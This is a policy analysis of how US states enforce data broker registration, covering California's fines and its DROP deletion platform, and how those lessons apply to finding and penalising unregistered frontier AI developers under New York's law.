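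The easiest method is to compare different states' registries. Texas did this to choose which companies to send notices to in 2024, a year before the two groups published their study. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Targets Unregistered Data Brokers*, a business that had registered in another state but not in Texas was likely to receive a notice.

A notice doesn't always lead to a registration. The Record named six companies that received violation notices from Texas in December 2024. By April 2025, Affinity Solutions was on the Texas registry, but HubSpot, Fifty Technology and Spectrum Mailing Lists were not. They may have persuaded the state that they were exempt, or ignored the notices. Spectrum was only on California's old list, so it may instead have stopped selling data.

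On 30 October 2024, California's privacy agency, the CPPA (now CalPrivacy), announced an "investigative sweep" for companies that had acted as data brokers in 2023 but missed the January 2024 registration deadline (IAPP, *CPPA to conduct data broker registry sweep*). By the following February, it had taken action against six companies (CPPA, 2025). Another, Accurate Append, registered only after investigators contacted it, according to CPPA's *Washington Data Broker Agrees to Pay Fine for Failing to Register* (2025). It was also missing from the Texas registry in April 2025, though it may have had a lawful reason.

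In November 2025, CalPrivacy set up a Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force within its enforcement division. Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency announces new strike force targeting privacy violations* (2025) lists the strike force's tasks as enforcing registration, enforcing the state's general privacy law against brokers and supporting DROP. By August 2026 the agency had penalised 14 brokers for failing to register (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026), and it announced another case in September.

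At least three of the brokers it penalised were among the 291 names that the two groups had sent it:

- Cybba, an advertising company in Boston, whose case CalPrivacy (2026) announced in August.
- SalesIntel, which sells business contacts.
- S&P Global, which the study grouped with its subsidiary R.L. Polk. Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* (2026) attributes its missed registration to an apparent administrative problem.

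A fourth entry, "David Rickenbacher", may be Datamasters, whose legal name is Rickenbacher Data. It is unclear whether the letter led to any of these cases. CalPrivacy's *Stipulated Final Order* (2026) against SalesIntel covers the period up to 29 June 2025, five days after the letter, but says only that the agency opened an investigation because the company had missed the deadline.

All four names were also on California's old registry. The agency could have found them by checking which of its own past registrants had disappeared, without looking at any other state's list. An annual check would take very little work, but it can only find brokers that have registered before.

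Data breaches can alert regulators to brokers that few people knew about, but only after the harm has happened. National Public Data became widely known in 2024 after a breach that reportedly exposed 2.9 billion records, including Social Security numbers. California then pursued it for not registering.

Complaints are a limited source for finding unregistered brokers, even in large numbers, because people rarely complain about companies they have never heard of. Texas opened an online complaints portal in July 2024 and received more than 2,000 privacy complaints in a year, according to an email from the Texas Attorney General. Texas also requires brokers to post a conspicuous notice on their websites, which should make them easier to recognise. But when Trojahn's volunteers tested seven registered brokers, they said they found no such notice in about two-thirds of their reports on broker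 websites, so a missing notice is poor evidence that a broker is unregistered.

Advertising is more useful, because a broker has to tell potential customers what it sells. SalesIntel's website offered more than 200 million professional contacts, and the agency quoted the site at length, much as it had used Datamasters' website in the earlier case. For people-search sites, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse suggested the even simpler test of searching the site for residents of the state.

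States could save work by sharing what they find. According to Mondaq, California and Oregon belong to a consortium of state privacy regulators, as do Connecticut and New Jersey, whose registries open in 2027. Mondaq did not list Texas or Vermont as members. The consortium's stated purpose is to enforce general privacy laws, but its members could also exchange lists of brokers that have admitted selling data nationwide.

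### An outside list of AI developers

New York cannot compare its register of AI developers with another state's, because no other state has one. But frontier AI developers are easier to identify than data brokers. Few companies can train a frontier model, and each needs so many chips and so much electricity that other businesses are bound to know something about it. An official could list the likely developers before the first deadline, then check which of them have not registered.

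| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published models and test scores | Developers that release or announce large models | Models for internal use, and training runs still in progress |
| Chip sales | Companies that have bought enough chips for a large run | Rented chips, resold chips and companies that design their own |
| Data centre records | Sites with enough power for a large run | Who is using the chips, and for what |
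| Cloud companies' customer records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Developers that own their chips or divide a run among suppliers |
| Reports from staff | Secret runs, and what managers knew about the law | Companies where nobody comes forward |

Published models are the best place to start. Epoch AI's count lists 12 developers above the EU's threshold. Its estimates can be off by a factor of two, so an official should also contact developers that appear to be somewhat below New York's threshold. Announcements won't help officials find a company like Safe Superintelligence, which plans not to release its early models.

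Chip sales could reveal such a company if it buys its own hardware. A developer needs about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier examples to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, and few companies place orders that large. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which build them into machines for someone else, so Nvidia's records may not identify the final user. Those records also wouldn't include the chips Google designs for itself.

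Data centres are hard to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 chips might draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. A site that size needs building permits and an agreement with a power company, and it is visible in satellite photographs. But none of these records identifies a particular training run. The owner may rent the building to a cloud company, which may rent the chips to several developers, some of which only run finished models for users.

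Employees are the only source likely to know both that a training run is happening and that managers have decided not to report it. New York's RAISE Act does not protect employees who speak up, and even SB 53's protection for reports of danger might not cover a missing registration. New York's general whistleblower law may protect someone who reports a failure to file, but an AI law should make this protection explicit. Even an employee willing to report may not know how much computing the whole run used, since an engineer at a large company may see the size of only one training stage.

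The two-list formula is of little use with so few companies. If an official finds 12 developers through published models and 10 through cloud records, with 8 on both lists, the estimated total is 15. An overlap of 7 would raise the estimate to 17, and an overlap of 9 would lower it to 13, so one doubtful match can change the total by about two companies. Both lists would also miss a developer that owns its chips and doesn't publish its models. It makes more sense to investigate each unmatched name than to estimate the total.

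A letter to each unmatched company could ask it to register or explain why it doesn't have to. Under the model clause set out earlier, a developer with more than half the threshold amount of compute would already have to file that explanation, so it would have less excuse for not replying.

### Who should report large compute customers

An official can collect much of this information without a new law, but would need one to get cloud companies' customer records, which are the most direct evidence of a rented training run. Tax collection suggests how much it can help to have someone else report the same information. For 2014 to 2016, the US Internal Revenue Service estimated that taxpayers misreported about 6% of income that banks and companies also report to it, such as interest and dividends, and about 55% of income that nobody else reported. The two kinds of income differ in other ways,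 but the gap is very large.

For rented chips, the duty should fall on the company that has the contract with the developer. That company knows the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours of use, while the owner of the building may know none of these. If one cloud company rents chips from another and rents them out again, each should have to name its customer so that officials can follow the chain to the developer.

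The reporting threshold has to be well below the registration threshold, or a developer could avoid reports by using two suppliers. A tenth of the registration threshold would be reasonable. On the earlier assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so a tenth is about 7 million. A customer would reach that in a quarter by renting about 3,200 chips continuously, at a cost of about $14 million. To avoid being reported for a 90-day run, a developer would have to split it among more than ten suppliers, which would be difficult because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

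The law should state the limit in operations, because newer chips do more work per hour. A supplier does not know how efficiently its customer uses the chips, but it knows their rated speed, so it could calculate the number of rated operations from its invoices. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 useful operations correspond to 2.5 × 10^25 rated operations.

Many of the reports would concern companies that run models for users but don't train large ones. The office could ask such a company for a short explanation and then excuse its cloud supplier from reporting it again for a year. Cloud companies would also object that their customer lists are confidential. Limiting each report to the customer's name, the amount of computing and the dates would address most of this objection, provided the office kept the reports secret.

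Banking law already deals with people who split transactions to stay below a reporting limit. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. A compute law could copy that ban and require suppliers to add together purchases by affiliated companies.

Cloud companies are not always independent of the developers they would report on. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply computing to Anthropic and own part of it. The law should therefore make suppliers liable for failing to report, whether or not the developer has filed.

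A developer that owns its chips has no cloud supplier to report it. It should have to report its large computing clusters itself, and the companies that sell it chips should report large deliveries as a check. The federal reporting duty that ended in 2025 covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips in these examples. That limit was too high for a threshold of 10^26 operations, because it would have missed a cluster of 50,000 chips, which could complete that many in 58 days. A limit of 10^19 operations a second would cover any cluster that could complete 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months or less.

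### The present state of the rules

As of early December 2026, none of New York's frontier AI law, California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act requires cloud companies to report large customers. The closest federal attempt was a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered American developers, and the department appears never to have finalised it.

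A related California bill from the same year, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers that rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to keep records that the attorney general could inspect on request. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which replaced it a year later, has no such requirement. The EU collects information about data centres above 500 kilowatts under an energy law, but the reports cover matters such as electricity use and do not name customers.

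New York's office could probably require registered developers to name their chip suppliers, since it can add to what developers must report. It does not appear to have the power to demand reports from the suppliers themselves. When registration becomes compulsory on 1 January, the office will have to look for unregistered developers using public records and voluntary help from employees and cloud companies.

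## Setting penalties and paying for enforcement

An agency can usually fine a company for each day it is unregistered. California fines data brokers $200 a day, and New York will fine large AI developers $1,000 a day. In both states, the company also owes the fees it didn't pay. Whether these penalties are enough to make companies register depends on what registration costs them and how likely they are to get caught.

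### What each state can charge

| State | Penalty for not registering | Most that a full year can cost, before unpaid fees | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, until the end of 2026 | $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year | $10,000 | $100 |
| Vermont, from 2027 | $200 a day, no cap | $73,000 | $900 |
| California | $200 a day, no cap | $73,000 | $9,500 from 2027 |
| Texas | At least $100 a day, up to $10,000 in 12 months | $10,000 | $300 |
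| Oregon | Up to $500 a day, and up to $10,000 a year | $10,000 | $600 |
| New Jersey | $2,500 | $912,500, if the state charges it daily | $5,000 to $1.5 million |
| Connecticut | Ban on selling or licensing covered data | Depends on the broker's sales in the state | $2,500 |

Once a broker's penalties reach the annual cap, it pays nothing more that year for staying off the registry. Brokers reach the cap after 200 days in Vermont, 100 days in Texas and 20 days in Oregon at the top rate. Todd Daloz, an assistant attorney general, told the Vermont House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development in January 2026 that his office had handled cases in which a company failed to register for several years and would have paid more without the cap. The most Vermont could charge for three missed years was $30,000, while the penalty at the new rate would be $219,000.

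New Jersey's penalty is severe compared with the others, but it is still smaller than the state's $1.5 million fee for the largest sellers. If the state charged $2,500 for every day of a year, the fines would total about $912,500. A company that owed the $1.5 million fee would therefore save money by paying the fines instead, unless the state also collected the fee.

California has used its power most visibly. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) had brought 17 enforcement actions against data brokers by mid-November 2026, according to its *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). That count probably includes a few companies that registered on time but gave a wrong answer. Vermont has settled at least one case, with a company that worked with airlines and sold consumers' data. The company denied being a data broker but paid the penalty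 and promised to register. Texas has sent more than 100 notices and sued Arity, the driving data company.

Connecticut and New Jersey have no registries yet, so neither has fined anyone for failing to register. New Jersey's regulators have also promised to consider complaints that parts of the law are unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

### California's cases

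Seven of California's cases appear below. For Accurate Append, Datamasters, LocateSmarter and SalesIntel, the number of days is the fine divided by $200.

| Company | Days | Fine for not registering | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Public Data | 230 | $46,000 | None reported; the company did not contest the case |
| Accurate Append | 277 | $55,400 | Register on time in future |
| Datamasters | 225 | $45,000 | Delete Californians' data and stop selling it |
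| S&P Global | 313 | $62,600 | Adopt written procedures for registering |
| LocateSmarter | 153 | $30,600 | Pay $79,890 for privacy violations and a $6,000 fee |
| Cybba | 262 | $52,400 | Publish figures on privacy requests |
| SalesIntel | 149 | $29,800 | Pay a $6,600 fee and publish figures on privacy requests |

An eighth company, the marketing firm ROR Partners, paid $56,600, according to the National Law Review's *CPPA Fines Nevada Marketing Firm for Violation of California’s Delete Act* (2025). That equals 283 days of fines at $200 a day.

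The California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of S&P Global Inc* (2025) describes the fines as "fixed at $200 per day". The rate doesn't depend on a company's size. S&P Global, a financial data company with revenue of about $14 billion a year, takes in enough to cover its $62,600 fine in less than three minutes. Datamasters, whose prices started at $40 per thousand names, would have to sell more than a million names at that price to cover its $45,000 fine.

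The rate doesn't depend on blame either. S&P Global believed it had registered, learned it hadn't when the agency contacted it, and promptly fixed the problem. Datamasters sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and at first denied doing business in California, yet it paid less. CalPrivacy compensated for this through the other terms it imposed. According to Wyrick Robbins, Datamasters must also keep records of any Californians' data it receives by mistake and send the agency a summary of its privacy practices after a year.

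The daily rate is fixed, but the number of days charged seems to be negotiable. When the California Privacy Protection Agency's board approved *In the Matter of LocateSmarter, LLC* (2026) on 10 August, the company was 191 days late and had not yet submitted its registration form, but its fine equals 153 days at the daily rate. The agency was more generous in *In the Matter of SalesIntel Research, Inc* (2026). SalesIntel's fine matches the period up to 29 June 2025, but the company appears not to have registered until its next filing was due in January 2026. S&P Global, by contrast, paid for every day until it registered.

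The agency can demand much larger sums under the state's general privacy law, including $1.55 million from Hertz and $2.975 million from FedEx in November. More than two-thirds of LocateSmarter's payment was for violating that law by making people give part of their Social Security number before they could opt out of the sale of their data. Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* warns companies that a missed registration can lead to a wider review of this kind. A broker with other violations to hide may worry more about the review than about the daily fine.

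A regulator also has to collect the fine, and a company with no money left can ignore an order to pay. National Public Data filed for bankruptcy after its data breach, and the court dismissed the petition. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that CPPA then brought an administrative case to recover the $46,000, and that its board issued a default order when the company did not respond.

### When it is cheaper to stay off the registry

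A company that cares only about money would compare two sums:

cost of registering = annual fee + cost of the duties that follow

expected cost of staying off = chance of being caught × (fine + unpaid fee)

A California broker that stays off the registry for all of 2027 and gets caught will owe $82,500, made up of $73,000 in fines and the $9,500 fee. The table compares the expected cost of not registering with the cost of registering, both for a broker with no other costs and for one that spends an assumed $40,000 a year on the duties of a registered broker.

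| Chance of being caught in the year | Expected cost of staying off | Cheaper choice if registering costs $9,500 | Cheaper choice if registering costs $49,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4,125 | Stay off | Stay off |
| 10% | $8,250 | Stay off | Stay off |
| 25% | $20,625 | Register | Stay off |
| 50% | $41,250 | Register | Stay off |
| 75% | $61,875 | Register | Register |

California raised its registration fee to pay for its registry and DROP, its deletion platform, but the increase also gave data brokers more reason not to register. Counting only the fee, registering is cheaper on average than staying off the registry once the chance of being caught exceeds about 11.5%. Under the old $6,000 fee, the threshold was 7.6%.

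The same calculation gives about 1% for Vermont under both the old and new rules, 3% for Texas and 6% for Oregon. California's daily penalty is higher than Texas's, but California needs to catch a larger share of offenders because its registration fee is much higher.

In Vermont, a broker that knew it was covered would save money by not registering only if it thought its chance of being caught was below 1%. Yet many brokers appear to be missing from the registry. Some may well have thought their chance was that low. Others probably didn't know about the law or believed it excluded them, and a higher fine would not have led them to register.

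The duties that come with registration may cost a broker more than the fee. A registered broker in California has to process DROP requests and publish figures on privacy requests. CalPrivacy has also proposed rules that would require brokers to hire outside auditors to assess their compliance (Appel, 2026, *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*). Losing data to deletion requests is probably a smaller expense so far, since DROP's 345,000 active requests come from less than 1% of the state's population. The daily fine for not registering adds up to $73,000 a year. If the duties cost a broker more than that, the fine alone would not make registering cheaper, even if the agency caught every unregistered broker.

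The real chance of being caught is unknown. CalPrivacy has penalised roughly seven companies a year for failing to register. If 100 brokers were breaking the law at any time, the chance would be about 7% a year, too low to make even the registration fee worth paying. If 40 were, it would be about 17%.

The fine for failing to delete data may soon matter more. A broker owes $200 a day for each person whose data it fails to delete after a DROP request (Gillies, 2026, *State Privacy Regulator Issues Second Decision Penalizing Out-of-State Data Broker*). The fine appears to apply to any broker that should have registered, whether or not it did. An unregistered broker with data on 1,000 people who have asked for deletion could therefore owe $200,000 a day, or $6 million after 30 days. Even a 1% chance of paying $6 million is an expected cost of $60,000.

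It is too soon to know how CalPrivacy will use this fine, because brokers only had to start processing requests in August 2026 and the cases in the table concern earlier periods. The fine does solve two problems with the $200 daily rate, since the total grows with the number of people affected and brokers are punished for avoiding the duties as well as for failing to file the registration form.

### What an AI developer would pay

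New York's daily rate is five times California's, but the companies it applies to are far richer. A developer that stayed unregistered for a full year would owe $365,000. That is 0.07% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for registration, and less than 0.002% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

According to the New York State Senate text, the developer would also owe its unpaid share of the office's costs. The office must give notice and hold a hearing before it imposes a fine. The same daily rate applies to a developer that files false information and doesn't correct it.

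Other penalties in AI law are larger:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, for a missing statement | $1,000 a day | $365,000 for a year | $365,000 for a year |
| New York, for other violations of the RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
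| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €15 million | $600 million |

New York's $1 million penalty might also apply to a missing disclosure statement. Staying unregistered would then cost a developer up to $1,365,000 in the first year, which is still small compared with the cost of a single training run of 10^26 operations, about $140 million.

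California has no register of AI developers, so its $1 million penalty applies to failures such as not publishing a safety framework. Only the EU's maximum fine rises with the company's size. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, including for failing to notify it of a model with systemic risk.

The size of New York's fine hardly matters for OpenAI or Google. Both are well known for training frontier models, and neither would want to explain to customers why it was operating illegally instead of filing a registration form. The fine matters more for a company that trains a large model in private. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught within a year, the expected fine is $36,500. Keeping the run secret from competitors could easily be worth more than that. An unregistered developer may also have skipped the Act's other duties,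 such as assessing catastrophic risk, and registering would draw attention to those failures.

### Alternatives to a flat daily fine

A legislature could instead tie the fine to revenue, as McKernon and colleagues proposed. At 0.001% of annual revenue per day, a developer with $500 million in revenue would owe $5,000 a day and one with $20 billion would owe $200,000. A full year of fines would cost either developer about 0.4% of its annual revenue.

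A fine based on revenue would be too small for a company with hardly any, such as a laboratory funded by investors, so the law needs a minimum fine, perhaps $10,000 a day. It also needs a maximum, because the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and a court might reject a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars for a missing address. A large fine would be easier to justify for a developer that hid a dangerous model than for one that misread the definition.

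An order to stop would cost a developer much more than any of these fines. The run in the earlier example used 50,000 chips that rent for about $2 an hour each, which comes to $2.4 million a day for all of them. Leaving them idle for one day would cost more than six years of New York's daily fines.

CalPrivacy has used orders like this against companies that sell data. It made Datamasters leave the California market, and it reached a settlement that required Background Alert, a broker that advertised that it could find "scary" amounts of information about people, to shut down or pay a large fine. In November it ordered Filson, a clothing retailer, to stop selling or sharing data collected from people's devices with advertising technology companies until it could certify that it complied with the general privacy law. The agency reduced Filson's fine to $217,987 because the company had shown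 that it couldn't pay several million dollars, but a stop order still works against a company that can't pay.

New York's ban on unregistered large developers is weaker than it sounds, because the section containing it lets the office enforce it only through fines and costs. The attorney general might be able to get a court order enforcing the ban under a general state law against repeated illegality in business, but it would be better for the Act to provide for such orders directly.

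A stop order can harm people who did nothing wrong, such as hospitals and software companies that depend on a model whose developer missed a deadline. An order against starting new training runs would avoid most of this harm, because customers could keep using existing models. It would also pressure the part of the business the register is meant to cover.

Personal liability is another option. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the US have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An AI law could require a senior officer to sign the compute figures and fine that officer personally for lying about them. A company that never files has no signatory, so the law would have to make someone responsible by default, probably the chief executive. Personal fines should not apply to honest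 mistakes, because officers would then demand legal opinions on every figure, and a short form would become expensive to file.

Publicizing enforcement cases costs the state almost nothing, and CalPrivacy announces many of its cases in press releases. Publicity probably works better on AI developers than on data brokers, because AI developers sell to businesses and governments that may check whether a supplier is obeying the law, while few consumers choose a data broker and so few can leave one. But publicity has little effect on a developer without customers.

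### Whether to give a warning first

A letter is enough to get some companies to respond. The Vermont attorney general's office sends subpoenas that explain the law and ask companies what they do with data. One of its lawyers told the committee that some reply within twenty minutes to explain why they are exempt or to apologise and promise to register. Others never answer, and the office must then decide whether to pursue a company on the other side of the country.

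California gives no grace period, as WilmerHale noted, and it has fined companies that reported their own mistakes. Clarivate Analytics and an affiliate mistakenly told the registry that they had sold data to a "foreign actor" because they misunderstood the term, and they wrote to the agency in March to correct the answer. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of Clarivate Analytics (US) LLC and DR/Decision Resources LLC* (2026), they paid $10,800 each. This equals $200 a day up to the day they wrote, so reporting the error stopped the fine from growing. But a company that notices an error the agency has missed may now decide not to report it.

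The opposite approach, a cure period, lets a company avoid the fine by registering within, say, 30 days of a warning. This is fair to companies that misread the law. But if every company gets a warning first, none has a financial reason to register before it arrives. With a cure period, a broker with a 10% chance of hearing from the agency would face an expected cost of $950, a tenth of the fee, instead of $8,250. Several brokers already behave as if this were the rule. Like Accurate Append, Cybba and The Data Group registered only after the agency contacted them, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *In the Matter of Cybba, Inc* (2026) and *Data Group LLC Decision and Stipulated Final Order* (2026).

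Under a better rule, a company that comes forward before the agency writes to it would owe only the unpaid fee, while a company that waits for the letter would owe the fine from the first day. Companies would then have a reason to correct their own mistakes, and waiting would still be risky because the letter could come at any time.

With AI developers, the office can send its letters before the deadline to companies that probably have to register. Few recipients could then plausibly claim they didn't know about the law. Companies the office has never heard of could still come forward without a fine.

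The following scale combines these ideas. It would apply alongside the model clause set out earlier, including its protection for honest exemption claims.

| What the developer does | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Registers late, before the office contacts it | The unpaid fee |
| Registers within 30 days of the office's first letter | The unpaid fee, and $1,000 for each day it was late |
| Is still unregistered after 30 days | From then on, $10,000 a day or a hundred-thousandth of its annual revenue, whichever is higher |
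| Is still unregistered after 90 days | The same fine, and a court order against new covered training runs until it registers |
| Hides a run or knowingly files false figures | The higher daily fine from the first day, and a personal fine for the officer responsible |

Fast enforcement matters more for AI developers than for data brokers. Cybba missed its deadline in January 2025, and the board did not approve its fine until August 2026. By then, an AI developer could have moved on to its next model. The office should be able to impose the smaller fines after a short hearing and go to court only for an order to stop.

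### Who does the work

Vermont's Secretary of State runs the data broker registry through a business services division, whose six employees handle every registered business in the state. They can tell when a broker's renewal is late but cannot fine the broker. Lauren Hibbard, the deputy secretary, told the committee that the team was "beyond capacity" and that her office relied on the attorney general to enforce the law.

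The attorney general's office finds cases through press reports, tips from privacy advocates and joint investigations with other states. It has also checked which brokers registered in earlier years and then stopped. Daloz thought that about twice as many brokers ought to register as were on the list. If a company insists that it is not a data broker, the office can sue, which takes a lot of staff time.

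Daloz explained that Vermont's new $20,000 bond is supposed to let the state collect ordinary late penalties from the bond without going to court. The idea comes from the state's rules for professional charity fundraisers. The bond covers 100 days of penalties at $200 a day. It would have helped with a broker like National Public Data, which registered late and may not have had the money to pay. It doesn't help with brokers that never register, because they never post a bond. The state also has to know if a bond lapses, and Daloz wasn't sure that the company issuing it would notify the state.

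CalPrivacy runs the registry and investigates brokers, so its investigators don't depend on another office for names. In New York, DIGIT, the state's AI office, will keep the list of developers and can levy the daily fine, but the attorney general has to bring cases for the larger penalties. The two offices should agree in advance on who writes the first letter and when DIGIT hands over a case. Otherwise, a developer could ignore the letter for months before either office acts.

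An AI register covers few companies, so it needs fewer staff than a data broker registry, but they need more expertise. A clerk can spot a missing form, but the register also needs engineers who can tell when a reported compute figure is too low for the number of chips.

### Who pays

Fines won't pay for enforcement. In the table of California's cases, the fines for not registering total about $322,000 over two years, while the registry and DROP cost about $6 million a year to run. The Delete Act also lets CalPrivacy recover its investigation expenses, but in its settlements with S&P Global, LocateSmarter and Cybba, each side paid its own costs.

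Most of the money comes from the fees of brokers that register. About 580 brokers paying $6,000 each bring in $3.5 million a year, and at $9,500 each they will bring in $5.5 million. Every broker that stays off the registry leaves the others to cover its share. If the state responds by raising the fee again, brokers will save more by not registering.

Vermont has less to spend. Its 292 registered brokers paid about $29,000 a year at the old fee and will pay about $263,000 at the new one, perhaps enough for two lawyers. Hibbard supported the increase mainly as a way to fund enforcement by the attorney general. One legislator suggested billing companies for the cost of investigating them. Daloz thought the idea worth considering, but said the office couldn't hire someone with money from bills it might never send. A fee gives the office a predictable income, so it can hire people before it has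 cases.

New York will divide the cost of administering its frontier AI law among the large developers. The Act calls for "pro rata shares" without specifying whether a share depends on revenue, computing power or simply the number of companies. If the work costs $5 million a year and ten developers pay equally, each would owe $500,000, which is more than the $365,000 fine for a year without registering. A developer caught after a year would owe both sums, or $865,000. Considering only these payments, not registering would be cheaper unless the chance of being caught was above 58%.

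California has the same problem with its broker fee, but it is worse here because so few companies share the bill. But the arrangement also gives developers a reason to tell the office about a competitor they know is training a large model, because if one of the ten did not register, each of the other nine would pay about $56,000 more. A data broker in California would save only a few dollars by reporting another.

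The office could reduce the temptation by basing each developer's share on its revenue. The smallest developers on the list, which are the hardest to notice, would then pay the least. If the legislature extended the register to companies with little revenue, as the model clause would, those companies should pay a flat filing fee of perhaps a few hundred dollars. The larger developers or the state's general budget would have to cover the rest.

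## What registration achieved, and how far the comparison with AI developers holds

For its first six years, California's data broker registry gave the public little more than a list of names. A resident who wanted her data deleted could look up each broker and write to it. By June 2026 the list had 581 brokers, the most since it opened in 2020, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy momentum builds* (2026). At ten minutes a letter, writing to all of them would have taken her about 97 hours, and many might not have replied. *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of California's registered brokers, cites an earlier test in which more than 40% of brokers did not respond to valid requests to see the data they held. Brokers could also refuse to delete most of their data, because California's general privacy law lets people delete only data that a business collected from them, and brokers get most of theirs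 elsewhere.

The list was more useful to people who study the industry. Because brokers now have to disclose sales to developers of generative AI, *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) could count 32 brokers that make such sales. But a resident who learns of these sales from a registry may not be able to do anything about them. Francis points out that some of the state laws require brokers to register but give people no new right to have their data deleted or to stop its sale.

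### How DROP works

DROP, which California opened to residents in January 2026, replaces all those letters with one request. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) and CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* describe the process:

1. The resident proves that she lives in California, using a system run by the state's Department of Technology. DROP records only that she passed.
2. She enters her name, email address and phone number. She can add her phone's advertising number and her car's identification number, which help with brokers that track devices or vehicles.
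3. DROP hashes these identifiers, so state employees cannot read them, and gives her a code for checking on her request.
4. Since August 2026, each registered broker has had to download the hashed lists at least once every 45 days. It puts its own records into the same format, hashes them and looks for matches. The format matters because "Ann@example.com" and "ann@example.com" produce completely different hashes.
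5. The broker deletes the data linked to each match. The next time it uses DROP, it reports whether it deleted the data, stopped selling it, found it exempt or found nothing. The resident may wait up to 90 days, or two 45-day cycles, to see the result.

A broker keeps just enough information to recognise the resident, and must delete her data again if it buys a new copy. Tobin (2026) writes in *The Fine Print*, a column on a privacy company's blog, that the broker may keep data she gave it directly and data the law exempts, such as public records. It can also leave backups alone until it restores or uses them.

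The researchers Parab and Katre, writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, put the cost of DROP at $4.8 million. The California Privacy Protection Agency requested the same total in its budget proposal, *Data Broker Deletion Request Opt-Out Platform*, with $2.477 million for 2025–26 and $2.34 million for 2026–27. The $4.8 million may therefore be the agency's request, including some running costs, rather than what it spent on building the platform. The agency also planned a $2.5 million advertising campaign, according to PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*.

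*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the agency's director as saying that, by 24 November, more than 600,000 people were using DROP and brokers had made an average of over 200 deletions for each of them. Those users are about 1.5% of the state's population, and the deletions total some 120 million. Running DROP and the registry costs about $6 million a year, or $10 per user, and few residents would have written 200 letters themselves to save that amount.

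But the brokers report the deletions themselves. Tobin notes that a broker enters the same code whether it deleted one phone number or a detailed profile. The Delete Act requires an independent audit of each broker every three years, starting in 2028, and CalPrivacy proposed detailed rules for these audits on 13 November. Tobin suggests that auditors check a sample of reported deletions against the data that brokers still hold. Without such a check, it is hard to know how much data brokers have deleted.

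DROP cannot reach an unregistered broker, which never downloads the lists and does not even show up as "pending" in a resident's results.

### How registered brokers handle privacy requests

The best evidence on what brokers do after they register comes from *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, FAccT 2026). California requires brokers to publish how many privacy requests they received in the previous year, such as requests to delete data or stop selling it. The researchers visited the websites of all 522 brokers then on the state's registry in June 2025, and again 45 days after the 1 July deadline for publishing the figures.

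They then examined the forms of 250 brokers to find out how easily a consumer could make a request. Fifty of these brokers had published no figures. They drew the other 200 equally from four groups, ranked by how many requests the brokers had received, and weighted the results to represent all 522.

| Finding | Share of brokers | Brokers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Published all the required figures | 9% | 522 |
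| Published no figures | 45% | 522 |
| Offered no way to exercise at least one privacy right | 43% | 250 |
| Made people fill in several forms with the same information | 43% | 250 |
| Demanded proof of identity where the law forbids it | 37% | 250 |
| Had a broken link, email address or phone number | 10% | 250 |

One broker made the researchers solve eight puzzles in a row to prove they were human before they could opt out.

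The 9% is a harsh measure, because a broker that published four of the five required counts still failed. Just over half published the number of deletion requests, and reporting improved after the deadline. For most kinds of request, brokers that published figures said they had complied with more than 80%. But those figures are self-reported and come only from the half of the industry that published them. Brokers that never registered may well behave worse.

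Gueorguieva and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the lack of a fine for failing to publish the figures. CalPrivacy has since required Cybba and SalesIntel to publish theirs as a condition of settling their registration cases. Hundreds of brokers break the rule, so enforcing it through individual settlements is slow.

The study also found problems in the registry itself. Brokers have to give the state the same counts that they publish, but when the researchers later compared the two sets for 457 brokers, only 27 matched exactly. In the 2025 registry, CalPrivacy had also replaced blank answers with zeros, so a broker that had received no requests looked the same as one that had skipped the question. A registry of AI developers could easily repeat this mistake with safety incidents, where the difference between "none" and no answer matters much more.

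DROP should outdate some of these findings, because a resident no longer needs a broker's own form to have her data deleted or stop its sale. She still needs the form for other requests, such as seeing what data the broker has on her.

### Whether a list is enough

Justin Sherman, who has led research on data brokers at Duke University, has criticised transparency laws for leaving the work to consumers. A person who reads the list still has to contact the brokers, who can keep selling her data in the meantime. *Brokering Safety*, an article in the *California Law Review*, makes a similar argument about victims of domestic abuse, who may have to negotiate with one broker after another to hide their address while also trying to stay away from the abuser.

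Defenders of registries reply that a regulator has to know which companies it regulates before it can do anything else. Gueorguieva and colleagues call this "a critical first step" and contrast the broker registry with New York City's Local Law 144. That law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits of them, but the city has no list of those employers. When Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found 18 audits and could not tell whether the rest were breaking the law or did not use the tools.

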